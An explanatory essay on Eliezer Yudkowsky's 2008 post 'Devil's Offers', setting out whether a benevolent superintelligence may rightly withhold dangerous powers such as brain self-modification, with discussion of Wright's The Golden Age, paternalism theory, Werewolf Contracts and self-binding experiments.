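# "Devil's Offers": Yudkowsky on what a benevolent superintelligence should withhold

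## The post, the novel it answers and the view Yudkowsky gave up

"Devil's Offers" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of his work deals with the danger that a superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly everything, would not care about people at all. In this essay he supposes that it does care, and asks what it should offer them. He argues that it may rightly withhold some powers, because people who could never have gained those powers on their own are likely to ruin themselves with them. The title refers to powers handed over in this way.

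Yudkowsky published the essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, a repost for readers going through the old essays together, dates it to 25 December 2008. The essay belongs to a series on what Yudkowsky called Fun Theory, his name for the study of what would make a very long and very capable life worth living. Bensinger's index in *Original Sequences* lists twenty-six posts under that heading, with "Devil's Offers" ninth, just after "Harmful Options".

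A sceptical commenter questioned the point of the series, since there seems little use in guessing what a wise machine would decide if the reply to every disagreement is that the machine knows better. Yudkowsky answered that people ask too little of the future, and gave as examples of what they ask for a god to rule over them and wonderful new video games. He also wanted an argument against theodicy, the religious attempt to reconcile a good god with a bad world. A sketch of a world designed with real respect for free will would show how poorly the existing one fits that description. And he hoped that concrete guesses would correct the impression that he wanted to build a god himself, though one reader told him that this post made the impression stronger.

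A singleton is a single agent or authority with effective control over the whole world. Yudkowsky uses the word only in passing here, but it matters because withholding a dangerous power works reliably only if someone can do it on everyone's behalf. If several superintelligences competed for customers, one could refuse to provide the power and another could sell it.

### Phaethon comes of age

The post opens with a long extract from *The Golden Age*, John C. Wright's 2002 science-fiction novel. Yudkowsky introduces it as "an iota of fictional evidence", which looks like a joke at his own expense, because Bensinger also lists an essay by Yudkowsky on the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. The novel describes in detail a society built on a rule that many people find attractive, though it can't show how real superintelligences would behave. Yudkowsky uses it to ask whether he would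 want to live in that society.

In the novel's society, the Golden Oecumene, superintelligent machines called Sophotechs serve the people, and coming of age means gaining command of one. Phaethon, the hero, is about to take the tests that decide whether he can. Most members of his house have to wait until their eighties to take them, and most fail the first two times. Many people reach a hundred before anyone trusts them with full adult powers. Phaethon's father, Helion, is letting him try five years early, despite criticism from related branches of the family's school.

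On the day itself, Helion is worried because his son will have godlike powers but still have human passions. He sees two temptations in this. One is to cut out human weakness by abrupt mental surgery, as a group called the Invariants have done, giving up their humanity to escape pain. The other is to indulge the weakness, as a group called the Cacophiles do. The society is no help against the second temptation, because it will gladly feed any vice a person has and then watch the result. Its first law is that it forbids no peaceful activity, so free people may harm themselves as they please, provided they harm nobody else.

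Phaethon calls his father's attitude a paradox. He says he can't be a child and an adult at once, and that if he is an adult, he can't be free to succeed but not to make his own mistakes. It is a good reply, and most defenders of individual liberty would recognise it. Helion answers that "mistake" is too small a word. With these powers, an adult who suffers a moment of foolishness or anger has time enough to delete his own free will, memory or judgement, and nobody may then force a cure on him.

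The reason is that the first law lets others mend a person's mind only if that person agrees. In ordinary life this rule does fairly little harm, because someone who has decided badly usually keeps the faculties needed to regret it and ask for help. In the Oecumene, a person can decide to remove those faculties. Only the altered person can then authorise the cure, and they may be unable to understand the question, or may understand it and be content. Helion says that good people therefore stand quietly by while other good people annihilate themselves.

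Yudkowsky complains that this society, however free, is a dreadful place to live. Its citizens must be stern for their entire lives, because one moment of weakness can ruin them. A superintelligence might manage such flawless conduct, but a human being can't be expected to, even at a hundred years old.

Yudkowsky gives no figures, but simple arithmetic shows why very long lives make the problem worse. Suppose a very steady person has a one in a thousand chance of a ruinous lapse in any given year. That person has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a century without one, about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand years, and less than a one percent chance of getting through five thousand. This assumes that the risk stays constant, and perhaps people would grow wiser. But for the odds to stay good over an indefinitely long life, the yearly risk would have to keep shrinking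 towards zero, which would be hard for people with human tempers.

The second part of the complaint applies even if nobody fails. A person strong enough to choose correctly every time might still not want to have to be that strong at every moment. The summary that MinibearRex copied from the Less Wrong wiki likewise says that such a life takes a constant stern will "that may not be much fun". This part of the complaint connects the post to the subject of its series, which is what makes a future good to live in rather than merely safe.

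Yudkowsky blames the Sophotechs for what went wrong in Wright's society, because they helpfully offer overwhelming temptations to people who would be in much less danger from themselves alone. He concedes that Wright would have had no story without this flaw. One reader instead blamed the rule against rescue, arguing that of course you should edit a ruined person back to sanity, by force if necessary. That would deal with Helion's case, but it would also mean altering the mind of someone who refuses, which seems more intrusive than never having made the offer. The novel has a milder remedy, the Werewolf Contract, which lets people appoint a guardian in advance. Yudkowsky doesn't mention it in the post, so "one moment of weakness" sounds harder to escape than it is in Wright's world.

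The general lesson Yudkowsky took from the novel is that "offering people powers beyond their own is not always helping them." He is therefore "quite ready to accept" that a superintelligence that cares about people may not offer them certain choices, though they might still gain dangerous powers through their own skill. He does not claim to know which choices it would withhold, and he dismisses some of his own more detailed suggestions as plots for novels.

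### The belief that was easy to sell

Wright's book especially stung Yudkowsky because he had once favoured something very like the Golden Oecumene. In what he calls his foolish youth, he thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people a wide range of options and then do whatever they asked. By 2008 he thought he had come to believe this because it was the easiest view to market to others.

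Yudkowsky explains why it was easy to market by describing a man he knows who drives across the country because he is afraid of flying. Flying is much safer, but driving gives the man a sense of control. Yudkowsky thinks people approach the far future in the same way. If they imagine having plenty of control over it, they can tell themselves they won't choose any of the awful things that come to mind. If someone else chooses, those things might simply happen to them. A promise of unlimited options is therefore soothing, whether or not it makes anyone safer. He doubts that it does, because decades of psychological research on errors of judgement have found that human choice is fragile and that people are poor judges of their own flaws.

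The alternative view was paternalism, which means limiting or overriding people's choices without their consent, for their own good. Yudkowsky says he was afraid of what other people would say about him if he accepted this view, and not much afraid of paternalism from a superintelligence. If he had believed it, he would have had to defend it in public, so he managed not to believe it. He kept telling people not to worry because a superintelligence would surely respect their decisions, and he believed that too.

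This confession does not show that the old view was wrong. It is one man's memory of his own motives, and a discreditable motive does not make a belief false. Many people have reasons unrelated to public relations for thinking that a powerful machine should do as people ask. The argument against that view has to rest on the fragility of choice and on cases like Helion's. But the confession is a warning that an opinion that flatters its audience's sense of control will quickly find believers, including its author.

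### What the Sysop promised

The "Sysop Scenario" is probably the closest written account of the old view. Yudkowsky described it at twenty-one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design for a benevolent AI. A Sysop (computing slang for a system operator) would be a superintelligence that served as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Yudkowsky placed it somewhere between a friendly genie and a law of physics. Killing, harming or altering people without their permission would be as impossible as violating conservation of momentum. People would have total freedom within their own domain.

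In the later essay's terms, a Sysop is a singleton, and Yudkowsky had an argument for having only one. If each new superintelligence founded its own community, everyone could pick the rules they liked. Most of these superintelligences might be good, but if enough were created, one would eventually be an aggressor, and it could conquer everyone who lacked an impregnable defence. If communities did have impregnable defences, a ruling class could torture its subjects and nobody outside could stop it. He argued that a single system underlying all the communities would prevent both outcomes.

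The promise to individuals was generous. The machine would develop advanced nanotechnology, make itself into the Sysop and extend its reach across the Earth. Then every living person could either upload, moving their mind onto computing hardware, or stay behind on Old Earth, perhaps just for a while to think it over. Those who uploaded would each receive a six-billionth of the Solar System, an equal share for everyone then alive, regardless of wealth. He also worked on the property law. A new citizen might have to start with a minimum allotment of matter and computing power, so that nobody could become poor within seconds by copying themselves. People who hated interference might hardly notice the Sysop until they tried, say, to turn their own matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

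The resemblance to Wright's society is clearest in the definitions at the back. There Yudkowsky describes a Sysop as ready to do whatever the inhabitants ask within the rules of citizenship, including making them superintelligent. His examples of requests it would refuse are killing another person, taking more than one's share, and uploading someone against their will, all of which affect other people. One of his stock summaries of a friendly AI's purpose was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" excludes harm that people request for themselves, much as the Oecumene's first law does.

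Yudkowsky does not mention the Sysop in "Devil's Offers", so its link to the view he gave up is an inference. The Sysop also fits one half of that view better than the other. It does as people ask, but after its one enormous opening offer it seems mostly to wait for requests, whereas the machine he imagined in his youth went around offering people options. He also hedged in 2001, calling the scenario his personal opinion and describing the fulfilling of requests as an interim result that a mature AI might revise.

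Yudkowsky had already met Helion's problem. He had quoted, as his favourite passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, a description of uploaded citizens whom nobody may touch without consent. A citizen who slid into insanity could spend tens of thousands of subjective years in confusion and pain, with a mind too damaged to authorise help. Egan's narrator calls this the price of autonomy. Yudkowsky asked how this society defined consent, whether the citizens had seen the danger coming, and whether they had authorised help beforehand. He treated the matter as part of the "fine detail" of friendliness. Seven years later, he regarded a very similar case as the great flaw in a utopia.

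Yudkowsky had changed his view at least four and a half years before his December 2008 essay described the error. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man who asks for one of two boxes because he mistakenly believes it holds a diamond, and denied that giving him that box would help him. He also denied that a genie would be helping if it explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway. He had used "volition" in 2001 to mean roughly what a person wills and asks for, but now used it to mean what the person would choose if better informed. He thought, but was not certain, that he had formed his general principle about powers while reading *The Golden Age*. Wright's novel came out between the 2001 design and the 2004 paper, so it could have contributed to the change.

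## The home-built neurosurgery kit: powers that are given and powers that are earned

In Wright's novel, people who want to change their own minds can ask a Sophotech to do it. Yudkowsky's alternative is a world where nobody will do it for them and no supermarket stocks a standard package. Anyone who wants to edit their own brain must study neuroscience until they can do it with their own hands, and must build their own neurosurgery kit, "metaphorically speaking, anyway". The operation is legal but very hard, and Yudkowsky calls this difficulty "something of a natural limiter".

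Yudkowsky immediately notices a gap in this. Some of the brain's pleasure centres would be relatively easy to stimulate, and someone who found one might never want to do anything else. One of the most ruinous uses of the kit is also one of the easiest, so more dangerous uses aren't automatically harder. His remedy is "we don't tell you where they are". But then the limit isn't entirely natural, because somebody knows where the pleasure centres are and has decided not to tell.

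The argument is that people who can build a tool for editing brains probably know a good deal about its effects. In the post, Yudkowsky only hopes that by the time people are smart enough to edit brains unaided, they will be smart enough not to. A month later he condensed the series into advice for writers of utopias, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). There he argued that if people who can build a gun already know what it does, they don't need a "smothering safety blanket". But "if that's the theory", then dangerous options need "correspondingly difficult locks". These locks are difficulties that people must overcome by their own skill before they can use a dangerous power.

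Gravity is Yudkowsky's example of a lock that nobody minds. People aren't offered the option of floating out of the atmosphere and dying, and they don't complain that gravity is a tyrant. Anyone who studies and works hard enough can build a spaceship. The world would be more dangerous if a six-year-old could build one in an hour with string and cardboard. The comparison may make locks look milder than they are. Nobody chose the strength of gravity to keep children on the ground, but a superintelligence that withholds the kit has made a decision, and people can reasonably ask it for reasons.

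### How difficult the lock should be

Yudkowsky's rule is that the more destructive an act is, the less outside help people should get with it. For a moderately dangerous power, people might have to do their own engineering, using science that anyone can look up. For a really dangerous one, they would have to do their own science as well. In the extreme case, he suggests that a singleton "might be justified" in prohibiting standardised textbooks in certain fields.

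Yudkowsky claims "three social benefits at once" for such a ban but doesn't number them. He most likely means that the ban keeps dangerous knowledge from people who haven't worked for it, that doing the work teaches people to rule out their own stupid hypotheses and fight their own overconfidence, and that everyone gets to make a major discovery at least once. The joy of discovery may require keeping "spoilers" out of public discussion. He dismissed the ban, along with other suggestions, as a plot for a novel, so it illustrates how far the rule could go and isn't a policy proposal.

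Unlike the other two benefits, the joy of discovery has nothing to do with danger, so it would equally justify hiding the textbooks of a harmless subject. One reader doubted that a ban was necessary or sufficient for it. Some people are content to solve a puzzle that someone else has already solved, but others want to be right about something new, which rediscovery can't give them. This reader expected the world always to be more complex than people's knowledge of it, in which case old discoveries wouldn't need to be hidden. *31 Laws of Fun* makes only the milder point that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out "is not always helping them".

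A reader called Cameron made the more serious complaint that the ban takes away the books explaining how to do especially dangerous things safely, so people aren't allowed to learn from others' mistakes and have to make them all themselves. With some sarcasm, Cameron asked for at least the casualty statistics for each prohibited field, and perhaps a graph of success rate against IQ and time spent on background research.

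Yudkowsky called this "a fair enough comment" and said his intuition came from AI, where naive people "simply fail utterly and completely to accomplish anything whatsoever" and hurt nobody. A researcher had to get quite far before reaching anything dangerous. Ignorance is a good safeguard in a field like that, since beginners' mistakes only waste time. But a beginner who operates on their own brain can do damage on the first day. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he said that having no earlier feedback and no second try was representative of the dangers of modifying one's own brain.

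He still held that a lock should be hard enough that whoever gets past it knows how dangerous the thing behind it is. He conceded that "make an AI" might not be a hard enough challenge, but making one alone on a 100 MHz computer with a gigabyte of memory probably would be.

His reply did not address the request for statistics, which is a pity, because publishing them would be a good compromise. A superintelligence could tell people what goes wrong, and how often, without revealing the method. People would then know the danger before they began.

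### Skill as a sign of wisdom

Another reader objected to the inference itself, saying that the ability to recreate a power from scratch did not seem a particularly strong clue that someone would use it well. That is surely right about ordinary life, where an excellent chemist can still become an addict.

If skill is only weakly linked to good sense, making people build the kit themselves protects them mostly by keeping almost everyone out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thousand people want the kit, and half would use it well while the other half would ruin themselves. Suppose also that building it is so hard that one in ten of the careful people succeed and one in twenty of the rash. Then seventy-five people get the kit and twenty-five of them are ruined, compared with five hundred if it were offered to everyone. A lottery with seventy-five winners would ruin about thirty-seven,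 so the link between skill and good sense saves only about a dozen people. Meanwhile, 450 careful people never get a kit they would have used well. The example leaves out the possibility that years of study might turn some rash people into careful ones, as Yudkowsky expects.

A later commenter defended letting people use whatever powers they can recreate, even though skill is a weak clue to wisdom. The commenter argued that a superintelligence that understood people well enough would need no clues, because it could disallow every choice that isn't actually good, but that this would destroy the feeling of free will. Letting people use the powers they can recreate is a compromise between danger and freedom. The lock is there to leave people a way through, rather than to find out who is wise. This is a better defence of locks than inferring wisdom from skill, though it gives up the hope that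 people who get through will be all right.

Knowing how to modify your own mind may not be enough. One reader pointed out that making a change is easier than debugging it. A commenter called Psy-Kosh imagined someone who asks to be less aggressive without realising that, in their particular mind, aggression is tied to ambition. Such a person might know how to reduce their aggression and still have no idea why they had stopped finishing anything. If the change also damaged their judgement, they would be less able to notice the fault and repair it.

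Psy-Kosh wanted a machine that would explain this, refuse the request and suggest a subtler change that achieved what the person really wanted. Psy-Kosh also thought it too harsh to require full mastery of neuroscience at the outset, since people might need a modest boost in intelligence to master it at all. The requirement would then deny them the boost they need to meet it. Yudkowsky's reply to Cameron gives a reason not to rely on advice alone. If people can ignore the machine's "No", one mistake is fatal, and those who think they can try a modification and always go back are the most likely to ignore it. This objection doesn't apply to Psy-Kosh's machine, which would refuse the request as well as suggest an alternative.

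Another option is to make the tool safer. The reader who raised debugging noted that people make knives with hilts. Similarly, a kit might allow small, reversible changes but be incapable of large ones. Yudkowsky asks whether a world where people can already shoot off their own feet gets incrementally better when someone offers incremental help along the way. He seems to expect the answer no, but it could well be yes for a kit with these limits.

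### Offers and choices

Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways a superintelligence might limit people's access to dangerous powers. The most intrusive is to stop them from using powers they have grown into. He expects that a mind that kept getting smarter at a healthy pace would eventually be able to edit its own source code and "bliss itself out". Preventing this would mean steering its growth off the obvious course or setting monitors over it, and he says that protecting people from their own powers "might take some twisting". In *31 Laws of Fun* he says that stopping people at that stage may be too much interference.

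The least intrusive option is for a superintelligence not to give people dangerous powers "from above" before the time is right. Between this and the most intrusive option, Yudkowsky puts the regulation of trade, where a superintelligence either lets people sell dangerous powers or forbids anyone to transfer them from one mind to another. He gives no verdict on trade, but the post's most drastic suggestion falls under it, because a textbook transfers a power from one mind to another.

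Yudkowsky explains that he called the post "Devil's Offers" rather than "Dangerous Choices" because giving people a power differs from letting them use their own. People can face dangerous choices that nobody gave them, as at a cliff edge, but whoever makes an offer shares responsibility for what follows.

In *Harmful Options*, the post just before this one, Yudkowsky had argued that an offer can harm people even if everybody refuses it, although an ideally rational agent could ignore an option it knew to be worse and lose nothing. He imagines a computer game with an always-visible side corridor that lets the player bypass every enemy, collect all the rewards and reach the goal. A player who never used the corridor would probably still enjoy the game less. He also imagines a devil who makes someone miserable solely by offering wishes that the victim never accepts. Withholding the kit avoids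 some of this harm, but perhaps not all, because citizens may still know that a machine could give them the kit and won't.

### Whether declining to offer is paternalism

Yudkowsky called the view he had been afraid to defend "paternalism". Whether merely refusing to hand something over counts as paternalism depends on the definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin says that one person acts paternalistically towards another if, by doing or omitting something, they interfere with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because they believe it will be for the other's good.

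The refusal to supply the kit easily meets the conditions about consent and motive. People who want the kit haven't agreed to go without it, and the superintelligence withholds it for their sake. It is less clear whether the refusal counts as interference, which Dworkin calls the trickiest condition. He describes a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and wonders whether she has limited his liberty or autonomy at all. He also describes a father who doesn't trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim on the money, so there seems to be no interference.

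Withholding a finished kit resembles the father's will, since nobody has a claim on what a superintelligence could make. Withholding the location of the pleasure centres is harder to classify. Dworkin counts withholding information as a clear case of interference when the person has a right to it, and whether people have a right to the facts about their own brains is a moral question that can't be settled by definition. He also counts "imposing requirements or conditions" as a clear case, and deliberately making a lock harder to open in proportion to the danger looks very much like that. So the lock Yudkowsky goes on to recommend probably is interference, though his mildest policy probably isn't.

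Some definitions of paternalism cover refusals more readily. *Internal and External Paternalism*, for example, counts an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's decision-making for their own good, either against their will or with indifference to their values.

Seana Shiffrin focused on the motive for refusing. In 2000 she defended the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets a court decline to enforce a grossly one-sided contract. Critics call the doctrine paternalist because it protects people from their own bad bargains. Shiffrin replied that a judge need not claim to know the weaker party's interests better than that party does, and may simply refuse to help one person exploit another. Refusing to assist a self-harming choice therefore need not be paternalist.

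Her argument applies only partly to the kit, because nobody is exploiting a person who wants to edit their own brain. The superintelligence would need another reason to refuse, such as not wanting to supply the means of anyone's ruin. And Shiffrin does count a refusal as paternalist if someone substitutes their judgement for another person's, about that person's own interests, because they consider their own judgement better. *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (Hausman, 2018) adapts one of her examples. Martha refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because she believes it is better for Mary to work it out alone. Martha has acted paternalistically, even though she has not limited Mary's freedom.

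Martha's reason is almost exactly Yudkowsky's reason for withholding textbooks. He argues that people predictably choose badly and that a superintelligence would see their flaws from a much higher vantage point. In *Harmful Options* he says that such an agent would be "second-knowing" people, not second-guessing them. Shiffrin has this motive in mind, so on her account the refusal he defends is paternalist. The same refusal might not be paternalist if the machine had a different reason for it.

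That does not make it wrong, since philosophers who object to paternalism usually object to some kinds more than others. A soft paternalist would interfere only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist might stop him even if he knows. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view but, as Coons and Weber note in *Paternalism*, questioned whether it counts as paternalism.

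Yudkowsky's lock partly resembles soft paternalism, because it holds people back until they understand the danger and then lets them go ahead, even to their ruin. But it may delay a student of neuroscience for decades, far longer than the few minutes lost by the man at the bridge. It also wrongly tests whether people can build the kit instead of whether they understand what it would do to them. A soft paternalist would hand the kit to anyone who passed an exam on the risks. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would still refuse those who couldn't build one themselves, which is hard paternalism towards informed people.

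Yudkowsky was cautious about paternalism among humans. In the comments on *Harmful Options* he wrote that adults are "very rarely justified" in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents, who know far more than their children and have both motives to care for them and a long history of doing so. He thought the case would be different for minds far beyond human level.

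Even if declining to offer something is paternalist, it could still be much less objectionable than forbidding it. Similarly, many people think doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal of a life-saving transfusion but may deny a request for a treatment they consider too harmful. *Refusals and Requests*, a paper in medical ethics, argues that the difference is smaller than it looks. It claims that doctors should not deny a request solely because they consider the treatment too harmful, and that the distinctions between doing and allowing harm and between positive and negative rights do not show otherwise. The paper grants that the duty to respect refusals is greater. On this view, prohibition would still be worse than withholding, as Yudkowsky holds, but "it would harm you" would no longer be enough of a reason to withhold.

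### Willing teachers and sole suppliers

The distinction between withholding and forbidding breaks down first with textbooks. Suppose a woman spends forty years working out the neuroscience for herself, as Yudkowsky would wish, and then wants to write it down for her friends. A ban on textbooks would stop her from sharing knowledge she earned. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism, where a rule restrains more people than it protects. His example is a ban on making cigarettes, which interferes with manufacturers in order to protect smokers. A superintelligence that kept its knowledge to itself could say it was only declining to make an offer, but it couldn't say that once it silenced a willing teacher. It would also have to restrict conversation, since one generous expert talking to friends would be enough to defeat a ban on books.

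The other difficulty is monopoly. If a singleton controls every source, customers can't go to a competitor, so its refusal has nearly the effect of a law. One reader, commenting about three years after the post, wanted to limit such refusals to outcomes that would horrify the people affected, such as eternal torture, complete destruction or the loss of the ability to be bored. The system would not refuse a request merely because it would make someone lose all their friends or all their money. Another reader asked how anyone could tell which outcomes were horrifying enough, and whether choosing to be cut off from friendship forever was one of them. A narrower rule would leave the monopolist with less to refuse, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes it covers.

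People can still build the kit themselves, so a singleton's refusal to provide it is not an outright prohibition. But the singleton controls how hard building it is by choosing which facts to publish and which materials to release. If it made this so hard that nobody ever succeeded, its citizens would be no better off than under a ban. For the freedom to be real, some people must be able to succeed, and over a long enough time some of those people will ruin themselves.

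## The Werewolf Contract: could people protect themselves instead?

A superintelligence that withholds dangerous powers has to decide for everyone which powers are too dangerous. Several readers of "Devil's Offers" thought this was unnecessary, because the superintelligence could offer everything and people who distrusted themselves could arrange their own protection beforehand. Restricting one's own later choices to guard against weakness or error is called self-binding. Ulysses did it when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

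### Miller's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

The commenter James Miller said Yudkowsky had forgotten the Werewolf Contracts in Wright's novel. These contracts let the guardian "use force, if necessary, to keep the subscribing party away from addictions", bad dreams and other self-imposed changes to the mind. Miller said that one moment of weakness is therefore not enough to ruin someone who has signed. Another commenter agreed, and added that a person also needs only one moment to approve a protection against all later moments of weakness. This commenter was therefore not sure that the odds favoured ruin.

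A commenter called ShardPhoenix wondered whether choosing a perfect guardian was any different from imposing the restrictions on yourself. Miller thought it was, because nobody can work out in advance what to forbid in every situation, whereas a guardian can decide as situations arise.

Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a later one. The two may share interests, but he doubted that the earlier self was in a better position to judge. He imagined a contract that lets the Church convert the signer back if they ever leave Christianity. In another, the signer agrees to be replaced by a rough copy of Richard Dawkins, which must then suffer eternal torture as punishment. Anyone who would refuse to enforce such contracts must already have a view about which states of mind are bad. He asked why not outlaw those states directly, without the contract.

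This dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a society could refuse to enforce contracts for eternal torture and still let people decide how much anger, ambition or piety they want their guardians to preserve. Ruling out a few terrible contracts takes much less knowledge of what is good for each person than running everyone's mental life. But somebody still has to decide which contracts to rule out, so self-binding does not remove central judgement altogether.

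Yudkowsky also argued on behalf of people who don't sign, such as Phaethon, who refuses a Werewolf Contract out of pride, as his father did. You could call him an idiot, Yudkowsky wrote, but many people are at least that stupid, and it is cruel to punish them horrifically for it. He asked why Phaethon should have to give up either his pride or his dream of adulthood merely because of the environment he was born into. Children under 75 don't need Werewolf Contracts because nobody gives them the powers, and Yudkowsky asked why "children under 750" should need them.

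Miller granted much of the point about past selves but said it didn't cover temporary lapses. His rationality varies, and over an endless life it will almost certainly fall far below today's level for at least an hour. His present self would be better placed to judge what he should do in that hour. He also compared the contract to the long terms and conditions that people accept when they download software. Courts wouldn't enforce a clause handing all your wealth to Microsoft, so nobody has to check every line for one. If courts did enforce it, people would be better off if their past selves had stopped them from giving too much away. A guardian would likewise save the signer from examining every offer for traps.

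Replying about Phaethon, Miller said that he valued freedom more than pride, and that Yudkowsky's kind of paternalism would reduce his freedom. But he conceded that if most people alive today moved into Wright's world, many would do themselves great harm, and he would prefer the Sophotechs to be somewhat paternalistic toward them. By the end, the two men disagreed more about whether people should have to ask for protection than about whether they need it.

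A later reader thought Yudkowsky's general point still held, because a signer could cancel the contract and then do the damage. The contract would then protect people only from lapses that end before they can cancel it. Making it impossible to cancel would make a foolish contract permanent. The same reader mentioned Orpheus, the richest man in the novel's history, who altered his brain so that his values never change and is now as out of touch as a crusader would be in modern Rome.

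### Delays and automatic resets

Delay is the obvious solution, since it stops a rash signer without trapping a determined one. One commenter proposed that people should have to spend a tenth of their lives on a dangerous choice, or at least ten continuous hours without changing their minds. Ten hours is enough for most tempers to cool, but someone who is grieving or has just adopted a new ideology could easily wait that long. A tenth of an eighty-year life is eight years, which is longer than most moods last, but also a long time to make someone wait if they had chosen well.

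Another commenter suggested an automatic reset, like the one in Windows XP. When a user changed the screen resolution, the computer went back to the old one after a few seconds in case the user could no longer see the screen. Someone objected that the reset exists because the computer can't predict whether the new setting will work, not to save people from weakness, and that users remain free to wreck their computers in other ways.

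A bigger difficulty with copying this for minds is that a bad change can leave the person willing to confirm it. A user who can't see the screen can't press the button to keep the new setting, so the old setting returns. But a person who has made themselves blissfully indifferent to everything else will gladly press the button. One reader similarly argued that trial periods suit changes to a person's abilities but not to what the person wants, because they would judge the trial by their changed wants.

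The reset would have to happen whatever the altered person said, and the restored person could then decide whether to repeat the change. In Wright's society that would be a forced cure, so the person would have to agree to it beforehand, in effect signing a Werewolf Contract that lasts perhaps an hour.

Several years after the post, another reader suggested making protection the default and letting people change the settings that affect them. This would help anyone who would be happy with a guardian but never got round to appointing one. If the safeguards took a long time to switch off, they would also protect people who only briefly wanted them gone. Default protection that is slow to remove seems to be the best alternative to withholding, because it leaves every power available but makes it hard to ruin yourself on impulse.

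### How much a second decision helps

The summary that MinibearRex reposted describes the danger as "a single failure of resolve, throughout your entire life". The risk of such a failure grows with the number of offers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Sophotech makes someone one ruinous offer a day, and the person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of yielding to each. If p is that chance and n is the number of offers, the chance of yielding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is about 31 percent over 100 years, or about 36,500 offers, and about 97 percent over 1,000 years.

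A superintelligence can't easily make people steadier without altering them, but it can make fewer offers. If it makes one offer a month instead of one a day, the risk over 1,000 years falls from 97 percent to about 11 percent. Yudkowsky's policy therefore helps even if it doesn't improve anyone's character.

Suppose that the person must accept the offer twice, on separate occasions, and that the two decisions are independent. The chance of accepting any given offer both times is one in ten billion. Over 1,000 years the risk of ruin is about 1 in 27,000, and over a million years it is less than 4 percent. If real people's decisions were independent in this way, a simple confirmation would nearly solve Helion's problem.

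The two lapses aren't independent, because whatever caused the first is often still there at the second. Someone who asks for the surgery while drunk, heartbroken or under the influence of a persuasive friend is much more likely than usual to confirm it. Suppose that one in ten people who yield once would yield again when asked to confirm. The risk over 1,000 years is then back up to about 31 percent, the same as the risk over a single century with no confirmation at all. A long waiting period helps far more than an immediate second confirmation because it gives the cause time to pass, but it does little against a mistake that a person keeps making for decades.

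The same arithmetic supports the commenter who said that one moment is enough to sign. Someone with even a 1 percent chance each day of deciding to appoint a guardian has a 97 percent chance of doing it within a year, and only about a 0.4 percent chance of having yielded to an offer by then. But this works only for people who waver. Phaethon refuses on principle, so his daily chance of signing may be close to zero.

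### How many people would sign

A field trial in the Philippines gives some idea of how many people bind themselves when they can. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a contract for smokers who wanted to quit. They put their own money into an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals, then took a urine test for nicotine after six months. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed or didn't turn up lost all of it to charity.

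Of 781 smokers whom the bank offered the contract, 83 signed, or 11 percent. On average they ended up risking about 550 pesos, or 11 dollars, which was roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in those six months. In a surprise test a year after the offer, people who had received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than people in the control group. Depending on how the researchers counted those who weren't tested, about 9 to 15 percent of the control group had quit. The contract evidently helped, although two-thirds of those who signed it failed to stop smoking. (Karlan was president of a company that offers such contracts online, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board.)

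The contract appealed most to people who had already noticed their weakness and were trying to manage it, which fits the worry about Phaethon. About 74 percent of signers had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who declined. Signers were also more likely to say they already avoided places that made them want to smoke. Only 28 percent of them smelled of cigarettes when the bank's staff approached them, against 46 percent of the others, so they weren't obviously the people in most danger.

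Take-up can be much higher when the commitment is easier. Giné and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for themselves, though not always the best ones. People might also be far more willing to sign when they risk losing their minds rather than 11 dollars. The smokers' failure rate is a poor guide to how well Werewolf guardians would work, because a guardian would physically stop a lapse, whereas the bank only charged for it. The low take-up is more relevant, because it suggests that a large share of people may go without protection unless it is the default.

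Earlier, in the comments on *Harmful Options*, a reader had hoped that people could at least trust themselves to limit their own options. Yudkowsky wrote that the problem would have a very simple solution if people could always be trusted to say when they were trustworthy. Someone with poor judgement may also misjudge whether they need a guardian. Yudkowsky did limit his own options in small ways, however. If he ordered dessert, he chose quickly and put the menu away so he wouldn't see what else he could have had.

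### Offers that nobody accepts

A perfect guardian would prevent anyone who signed from accepting a ruinous offer. The remaining case for withholding offers would be that they do harm even when people refuse them, which is the premise of Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options*. He argued that considering an option takes effort, and joked that you could write an invincible chess program in one line if its only legal move were the winning one. He also argued that people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so someone who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen, and passes up thirteen, may enjoy it less than someone who picked from two.

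His best-known evidence was an experiment with cookies. As he remembered it, people who were offered a cookie and refused it did worse on later mental tests than people who ate one or never saw one. The study is almost certainly *Ego Depletion*, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998. They seated two groups of hungry students in front of chocolate cookies and a bowl of radishes, in a room that smelled of fresh baking. They told one group to eat only the sweets and the other to eat only the radishes. A third group saw no food. All three groups then tried to solve unsolvable geometric puzzles. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for the students who ate sweets and 21 for those who saw no food.

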